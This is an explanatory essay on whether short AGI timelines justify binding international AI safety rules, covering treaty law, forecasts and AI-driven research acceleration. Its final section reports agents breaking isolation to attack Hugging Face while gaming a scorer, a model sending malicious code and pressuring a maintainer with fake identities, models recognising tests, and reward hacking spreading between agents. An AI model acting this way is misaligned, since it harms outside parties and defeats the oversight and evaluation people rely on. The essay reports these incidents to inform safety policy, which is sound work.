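# Do Short AGI Timelines Justify Binding International AI Safety Rules Before Control Methods Mature?

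## What is being argued, and what do the terms mean?

Leading artificial intelligence companies, including OpenAI, say they aim to build systems that outperform people at almost every kind of mental work. Their researchers do not yet have reliable ways to keep such systems under human control. Some scientists, campaigners and governments conclude that states should agree on a legally binding treaty now, without waiting for reliable control methods. Critics answer that a treaty written this early would turn guesses into law and hold back a technology that already helps in medicine, research and education.

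The public dispute goes back to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories, eventually 31,810 of them, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The institute added in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to stop AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to treat the danger that AI could wipe out humanity as "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's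 *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders from Meta. The statement contained no proposal, so people with opposite views on treaties could sign it. Its organisers wanted to open up discussion, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported.

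The third text, the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, went much further. It called for a ban on developing AI that far outperforms humans until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The 2023 letter asked for at least six months, but the statement gives no date and doesn't say who would judge whether either condition is met. The institute lists 134,015 signatures. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed, denied that this was a ban in the usual sense and called it a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). In a US poll the institute released with the statement, 64% of respondents opposed building superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe, and 5%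 supported the status quo.

### The terms

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. One such system could draft a firm's contracts, keep its accounts and design its next product as well as the professionals who do those jobs. Forecasters define the term differently, so two people who disagree about the date of AGI may be forecasting different things, and the choice of definition can settle whether AGI already exists. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems from 0 to 100% with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. The models of 2025 knew a great deal but fell short because they were poor at storing long-term memories and, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*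 (2026) points out, this test requires them to match people in every ability it covers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions, partly because human thinking is not itself general, and favours measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks.

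Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, for example a single system that outdoes every living specialist in virology, cryptography and military planning. Small differences of wording would matter in a legal text. The 2025 statement's preamble refers to "essentially all cognitive tasks", while the press release that Hardin wrote for it has "most cognitive tasks", and a ban on the looser wording would take effect sooner. (Since September 2026 US agencies have also used "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general, which is a different sense altogether.)

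A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. It is most useful when it gives probabilities for different dates, such as a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2036, because a single date such as 2033 leaves out how unsure the forecaster is. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. An aligned coding assistant, told to make a program pass its tests, fixes the program instead of changing the tests. Control methods are all the technical means of keeping AI under human direction, including alignment training, monitoring, containment and testing. For example, a second model might watch the coding assistant and halt it when it tries to delete its logs. This is a control method whether or not the assistant is aligned. *The 2026 Singapore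 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, covers both risk assessment and the design of trustworthy systems.

These methods are meant to prevent loss of control, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Most writers have misalignment in mind as the cause. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people could lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, in which case solving alignment would not be enough.

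Recursive self-improvement is AI building better AI with little or no human work. For example, a model might devise a more efficient training method, and a successor trained with that method might devise a better one. This is the proposed route from human-level AI to superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues say they think this process could lead from automated AI research to substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects unaligned superintelligence to be catastrophic, and they want AI development halted before human-level systems can automate the research.

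### What makes a rule binding

A binding rule creates a legal duty under international law. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* gives four tests for a treaty: the parties must intend to create legal rights and duties; they must be states, or international organisations with the power to make treaties; international law must govern the instrument; and it must be in writing. The instrument's title hardly matters, so a "convention", "protocol" or "agreement" can be a treaty.

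A treaty becomes law in stages. Negotiators adopt a text, and governments sign it. If the treaty requires ratification, a state that has signed is not yet bound by its terms, but must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat its purpose. The state consents to be bound by ratifying, normally after it has obtained domestic approval and passed the laws it needs. The treaty enters into force once its own conditions are met, commonly a fixed number of ratifications and sometimes ratification by a particular category of states. Any stage can stall. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986) needs 35 ratifications from states and is still not in force forty years later. A treaty in force binds states, and it applies to AI companies through the national laws those states pass.

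A political declaration is not legally binding. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, governments often choose the word "declaration" to show that they are stating aspirations and not accepting legal duties. Some documents called declarations are binding, however, such as the 1984 British–Chinese Joint Declaration on Hong Kong, which is a treaty. In Paris on 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) carries the label "diplomatic statement". A state that ignores it will face some embarrassment but no legal consequences.

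A company pledge is even easier to drop, since the company can rewrite it alone. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that most such risk management remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law. Binding instruments are rare. The Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* (2026) lists 103 documents on AI governance from 2020 to 2026, five of which are legally binding.

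### The argument for binding rules now

The case rests on five premises:

1. Human-level AI may arrive within a few years.
2. Control methods will probably not be ready by then.
3. Slowing or limiting development would make the outcome safer.
4. The gain in safety is worth the cost.
5. A treaty that works can be made in time only if work starts now.

Scher and colleagues defend all five, as does Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). Both begin their arguments about control by pointing out that a model's behaviour emerges from training on huge amounts of data, rather than from instructions engineers write line by line, and that nobody can tell from the trained model why it acts as it does. Scher and colleagues add that developers have not solved much easier problems, such as stopping users from talking a model out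 of its restrictions. They acknowledge that their proposal would forgo useful AI, give up the US lead, burden industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they regard even a 10% chance of human extinction as intolerable.

The urgency comes from verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. Inspectors can monitor AI development today because it takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Its scale is usually measured by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Over five years that is a factor of 243, so a capability that takes 10^24 operations now would take about 4 × 10^21, which a much smaller and better-hidden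 cluster could perform. Miotti thinks the resources needed for superintelligence might become too small to monitor within a few years.

Supporters do not have to be certain of these premises, but their argument needs all five to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, all five would be true about one time in three. The premises are not really independent, so that figure is only an illustration. A one-in-three chance would be ample reason for a precaution that imposes little burden but a much weaker reason for a ruinous one, so a good deal depends on what the treaty would require.

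### The argument against

Opponents can grant that the danger is real but object that states would be writing rules about systems nobody yet understands, and that such rules will regulate the wrong things. For example, Scher and colleagues propose a compute limit but concede that nobody knows what scale of training produces particularly dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computing power when it answers. A cap on training operations could leave many of these improvements untouched while blocking harmless work.

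Delay can also do harm. If AI speeds up medical research, a treaty that holds AI back for years will lead to deaths, even though no one will be able to name the people who died. A mistaken treaty is also hard to fix. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, an amendment needs the consent of all the parties unless the treaty provides otherwise. One state that benefits from an obsolete rule could therefore keep it in place. Drafters can include an easier amendment procedure, but the negotiating states have to agree to that too.

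Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. Their report drew on more than 100 experts and makes no policy recommendations. Supporters and critics of early binding rules accept that both errors are possible, but disagree about which is worse and which can be reversed. Critics say a bad treaty might last for decades. Supporters reply that countries can at least renegotiate a treaty, but nobody could negotiate with a superintelligence that had escaped control.

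### From incident reports to a ban

"Binding rules" can range from a duty to share information to bans on particular dangers. A light version would be a treaty that turns the Paris pledge to share warnings about serious incidents into a duty. A stricter version would require testing. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint text by leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission, seeks compulsory tests for frontier models and possibly an international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Others would outlaw particular dangers. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures asked for agreement by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines", according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). The news agency UNB quotes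 Russell comparing red lines to the rules for medicines and nuclear plants, whose makers must prove safety before they can sell.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, has suggested a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and institutions first and leaves detailed limits to later protocols. States protected the ozone layer this way, with a convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Balakrishnan told the United Nations that it was too late to call for a halt (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Pacing, which means slowing the growth of capability without stopping it, goes further than most testing regimes. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed calls for pacing at the same UN meeting but thought the urgency required practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). Miotti and Scher's group both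 want prohibition, the most restrictive option, which could last for decades in the version Scher's group proposes.

The five premises do not support all of these equally. A duty to report incidents depends on hardly any of them. For example, someone who expects human-level AI in 2060 and thinks slowing down achieves nothing could still want governments to hear about each other's accidents.

Mandatory testing fits this argument less well, because its appeal rests on the claim that control methods are not ready, yet testing is itself a control method. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Someone who sees this as a fixable engineering problem may think testing is enough, but anyone who finds it very worrying has reason to distrust a treaty that lets models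 go ahead once they pass, and to look towards limits on development.

The argument for a ban requires a strong form of every premise. The danger must come soon, before control methods are ready; researchers must be able to use the delay to make AI safer; the benefit must exceed the loss of decades of progress; and the rivals who matter must comply. A person can accept the danger without supporting a ban. Garekar reports that Balakrishnan listed loss of control among the main risks but still ruled out a halt, because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake for companies.

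The premise about starting now concerns lead time, the period from the start of serious negotiations until a treaty is in force and states can verify compliance. A long lead time is a reason to open talks early on almost any of these rules, but it is little help in choosing among them. It can also count against the most ambitious rules, since the sooner human-level AI arrives, the less time there is to negotiate and ratify a ban.

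## How soon could human-level AI arrive?

The case for a treaty rests first on the premise that human-level AI may arrive within a few years. That premise looked much stronger at the end of 2026 than at the start. On 5 November METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Within two weeks several prominent forecasters had moved their dates earlier, some to 2027. Others still expect human-level AI in about 2040, and the new evidence only partly addresses their reasons.

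### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes unusually detailed forecasts that divide progress toward superintelligence into milestones. An automated coder has arrived when the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher has arrived when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. The next milestone is "top-expert-dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. Of the three, this is the closest to human-level AI, but it is more demanding because human-level AI only has to match skilled people.

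In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the superhuman researcher would probably arrive during 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. That is the right assumption for judging a treaty, because it shows what would happen without one.

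Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, previously thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects this and other changes of mind. The most alarming is that of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

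Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion (very fast recursive self-improvement) would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median for full automation was 2040, which is probably much sooner than he once expected. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that he used to argue for 30 to 35 years or more. That earlier forecast was for AI that drives substantial economic growth, so the two are not strictly comparable.

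Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, gives 2038 as his median estimate for the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the pace of science. His 80% interval, in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), runs from about three years to more than a hundred. He gave these estimates in July, before METR's report.

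### From task lengths to a date

Many forecasts start from what METR calls time horizons. METR records how long human professionals take over a set of software, cybersecurity and machine learning tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon manages about half of the tasks that take a professional five hours, more of the shorter ones and fewer of the longer ones. The horizon doubled about every seven months until the middle of 2024 and has doubled about every four months since, according to Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*

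To turn this into a date, a forecaster needs today's horizon, the doubling time and the horizon at which AI could replace the people concerned. The wait is then

doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon).

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Suppose AI can take over software engineering once its horizon reaches a working year, or 2,000 hours. That is 167 times longer, which takes 7.4 doublings. At four months each they take about 30 months, so the date is July 2028. Other inputs give other dates:

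| Required task length | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | July 2028 | May 2030 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | February 2029 | April 2031 |

Serious forecasters have used values across most of this range. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the required length from three years to one because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. At the faster pace, that change alone moves the forecast six months earlier.

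The starting value is also uncertain. METR has few very long tasks, and for many of them it has to guess how long a human would take. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon therefore runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a gap of 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress. By July the best models had reached the top of METR's scale, so it had become hard to tell whether the trend was holding.

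The dates in the left-hand column also depend on how reliable a system must be. No company would replace its engineers with a system that fails half the time, so Kokotajlo requires an 80% success rate rather than 50%. If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, each date moves nine months later. Letting the model try again would not always help. Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that a model always completes a third of the tasks at its 50% horizon, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest.

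Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimated that AI was four years away from completing month-long tasks with 80% reliability, assuming the length of tasks it can complete doubles every 170 days. That would still fall short of human-level AI. Automating research engineering would then probably take more than another year, and automating the rest of AI research perhaps another three to eighteen months.

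All of these dates assume a constant doubling time, and forecasters disagree about that too. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, AI reaches a time horizon of one working year in November 2027 instead of July 2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call the method's weaknesses "huge" in their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and say it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. Time horizons are good evidence that AI is improving quickly, but they are a poor guide to the year it will reach human level.

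### AI's part in its own development

If AI speeds up AI research, progress will be faster than past trends suggest. Anthropic has published the most figures on AI's role in this research. In an October 2026 securities filing reported by Infobae, the company said its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. A month earlier, Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

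Writing code is only part of research, and staff spend less time on it as AI does more. Choosing what to try next matters more, but the evidence that AI can do this well is weaker. Wiblin describes a test of whether Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model, could suggest a better direction than the company's researchers had taken. It did so in 64% of cases, but Anthropic had picked cases where the researchers thought they had gone wrong. Where they thought they had chosen well, AI had a better idea only 20% of the time. AI models also judged which ideas were better.

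Forecasters put such evidence into their models as "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up people's work. In August the AI Futures Project assumed that the extra speed, uplift minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that engineers already worked twice as fast with AI, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that a twentyfold uplift would amount to an automated coder. On these estimates, the extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. The date depends heavily on the starting uplift. Kokotajlo regards 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as something like a lower bound, and starting there moves the date to spring 2030.

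METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed more minds in November than any other evidence. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

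Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. Suppose half of normal progress comes from more computing power and half from better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, total progress doubles only if algorithmic progress triples (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of chips is fixed, tripling algorithmic progress takes nine times the work. Cotra allows for algorithmic progress two to three times as fast, which would take four to nine times the work. She then raises the estimate to about ten, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12x.

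With METR's lower figure of 1.4, algorithmic progress would have to be only 1.8 times as fast, and researchers about three times as fast, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra's reasoning also shows why automated research might not keep accelerating. If making researchers ten times faster only doubles progress, the shortage of chips for experiments is holding them back. Wiblin thinks research at a company that replaced all its staff with AI might double in speed or become ten or twenty times as fast, and that nobody knows which.

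Lifland and colleagues read METR's estimates as an acceleration of 1.7 times due to AI alone. Their August model had not expected this: even its most aggressive version gave such a pace less than a 4% chance by November. They then tried several ways of dating the superhuman researcher:

- A straight-line extension of recent gains in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027.
- Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated lead to late 2027.
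- Staff reports of uplift lead to mid 2028.
- The runs of the August model that happen to match METR's estimate have a median of February 2027.

These dates are close together, but most of them rest on data from the same company, so they are not independent. The last method is the weakest because it keeps a handful of runs from a model that had just failed, and Lifland and colleagues could not say with any confidence why the model had failed. METR's findings are a good reason to take 2027 seriously, but they are not enough to make it the date to plan around.

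### How the forecasts have moved

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence, all by the end of 2027. They later added that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. Over the following months, many forecasters moved their forecasts later. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was not the large jump that some had expected, and Redwood Research cut its probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. According to Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, people's timelines were longer by the end of the year than they had been before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step.

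Coding agents then became good enough to work on a project unsupervised. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and in February Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours. In the first-quarter update, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time after METR published new data.

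The August update changed little. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, but he thought this was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. Three months later he joined the others in expecting a superhuman researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, had found that real progress was about 65% as fast as in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure later revised to 75%. By November they and their colleagues thought that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

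Forecasts that swing this far in a year, including November's, deserve some distrust. But lately the errors have mostly been underestimates of progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic, since what they promised within six months generally took six to eighteen. These results make it hard to dismiss the short forecasts as salesmanship, although 18 months is a short record and being right about benchmarks in 2026 doesn't guarantee being right about 2030.

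### What exactly is due to arrive?

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Mowshowitz sums up Patel's new view as superintelligence by 2030, though AI that matches the best experts in every field is closer to human-level AI. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define that term precisely before judging the prediction, and then gave it about a 6% chance. Definitions also differ on whether AI must do physical work. A long-running question about general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus requires a system that can also assemble a model car. Someone who expects AI to do all office work by 2028 could reasonably give that question a much later date.

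*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and shows how much forecasts can depend on the question even within a single group. Some were asked when machines would outperform people at every task, and their combined forecast gave even odds by 2047. Others were asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, and their forecast was 2116. The answers differ by 69 years, although the two milestones are nearly the same. The survey predates useful coding agents, so its dates count for little now, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about any single forecast.

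Ord's list of fourteen mistakes includes using the same words for different things and forecasting what could happen instead of what will. The AI Futures Project had been unclear about which it was forecasting, and since August it has forecast only how fast AI could come if only technical limits held it back. Ord also warns against quoting a date without its error bars and against dismissing experts who disagree.

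Several of the other mistakes Ord identifies concern extrapolation. People assume that the current benchmark is the last one, but each time AI has mastered a test, it has turned out to lack some further ability. They extend trends that have no clear finish line, such as time horizons. They also assume that inputs will keep growing as they have, although part of the growth in computing power came from diverting chips from other uses, which cannot continue forever. Wiblin expects that source of growth to run low around 2030. If AI has not reached human level by then, progress may well slow down.

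Ord also separates intelligence from capability. He compares a newly built superintelligence to a brilliant graduate, who would still need experience to run a large company. He estimates the extra delay at six months to twenty years, depending on the job. This delay matters less for a treaty than for the economy, because an AI system could be dangerous long before it could run such a company.

### Work that nobody can mark

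The main disagreement is probably about what AI research requires. Ord thinks it is a mistake to treat it as just programming or just "hill-climbing" (making many small changes and keeping whatever improves the score). Current AI is very good at both, so if they are enough, the short forecasts are about right. But if progress also needs new concepts of the kind researchers find once in a decade, AI may speed up the routine work and then stall.

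The doubt comes from how developers train models. They have a model attempt a problem many times, check each attempt automatically and reinforce whatever worked. This method suits code and mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer. But Ord points out that an AI learning to run a profitable café this way would have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first.

The results fit this explanation. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check is about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. On randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies, it estimates a horizon two or three times shorter than on METR's. The horizon on the tasks that are easiest to check is therefore 40 to 60 times longer than on ordinary work at an AI company. If the horizon on ordinary work also doubles every four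 months, it will take nearly two years to close that gap.

Outside software, AI has done worse. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco that Andon Labs, a testing company, put under AI management. After two months, the café's bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000, and its AI manager had twice impersonated Andon employees to try to get an alcohol licence. The shop went from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. In a simulated vending machine business, the best models turned $500 into about $10,000, up from about $1,000 a year earlier, but the test's designers think a good human player could make over $60,000. There is no common scale for comparing AI's performance in software and in business, so nobody can say whether the gap is closing.

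METR's November findings do not settle this. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. But AI does not need to be good at running cafés to automate AI research. If it first becomes superhuman at research, it might work out how to train itself for other tasks. So the gap is a stronger reason to doubt a 2027 arrival than to expect human-level AI to take decades.

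### Probabilities by year

The table shows the chance, under three of these forecasts, that the milestone has arrived by the end of each year. It omits Patel and Christiano because they did not give probabilities for a series of dates. A tilde marks a value linearly interpolated between the forecaster's figures. Ord's figures are 10% in mid-2029, the lower end of his 80% interval, and 50% in mid-2038. Erdil's are 20% by the end of 2028 and 50% by the end of 2040. These come from two forecasts, of an intelligence explosion and of full automation, which the table treats as points on one curve. Lifland and colleagues gave a range only for the period before 2028, and it serves as a minimum for later years because a cumulative probability cannot fall.

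| By the end of | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026: AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Erdil, November 2026: intelligence explosion, then full automation | Ord, July 2026: transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 35–65% | under 20% | under 10% |
| 2028 | at least 35–65% | 20% | under 10% |
| 2030 | at least 35–65% | ~25% | ~17% |
| 2035 | at least 35–65% | ~38% | ~39% |
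| 2040 | at least 35–65% | 50% | just over 50% |

If we take 50% as the middle of the first column and weight the columns equally, the chance of human-level AI is at least 30% by the end of 2030 and at least 42% by the end of 2035. These figures mix three definitions, and nobody has made exactly this forecast, but they are reasonable for someone who cannot tell which of the three is right. Even Ord's numbers alone give about a one in six chance by the end of 2030.

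## Are methods for controlling AI keeping up with its abilities?

The case for a treaty also assumes that control methods will not be ready when human-level AI arrives. Methods would be mature if developers could predict how a system will behave in new situations, detect hidden aims, and show an outsider the evidence. Aircraft makers can do roughly this for a wing. They calculate the load that will break it, scan it for cracks too small to see, and give the results to a regulator.

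No AI developer could do the same at the end of 2026. In July, models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real targets during tests of their hacking skills, which the testers had not expected. Newer Anthropic models behave much better, but they also recognise tests more often, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement would hold outside tests.

### Two attacks in July

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) to work on a hacking benchmark. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, but by 13 July about 1,200 had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

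In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, reconstructed six days of events at OpenAI (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. These agents looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. More than 90% of the 533 agents exchanging messages while the attack grew soon joined it. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because it would help the other agents cheat. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the rest. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning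 shot and possibly the last.

Later that month the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident. According to its *Incident Report*, staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. They counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used several fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

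The conditions were unlike ordinary use. UK AISI had left the internet open and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt gave the agent the impression that no permitted solution existed, but in others the agent had the instructions it needed and still went out of bounds. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. UK AISI, whose job is to predict such behaviour, had wrongly assumed that models with alignment training would not need that instruction.

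Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. Anthropic also found four earlier cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests built by an evaluation partner. A configuration error had connected those tests to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases, which dated from January and was found in August.

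Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: biased reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both faults in the safety documents for earlier models but had not managed to remove them.

### Good answers and bad behaviour

After the incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed it at UK AISI in a simulation with no internet connection (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Just before the attack, Mythos 5 had relied on a summary of its own work. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly whether an attack would be harmful.

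With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. (They counted preparing an attack as continuing it.) Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. For three of the five, the gap between what they said and what they did nearly disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

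A model's answers about right and wrong are therefore a poor guide to what it will do halfway through a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that alignment training carries over less well to such tasks than to direct questions. They could not test this because they lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trains its models.

Testing one agent at a time is also a poor guide to how agents behave in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code was wrong, and the agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it.

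When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could see a shared record in which the checker had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

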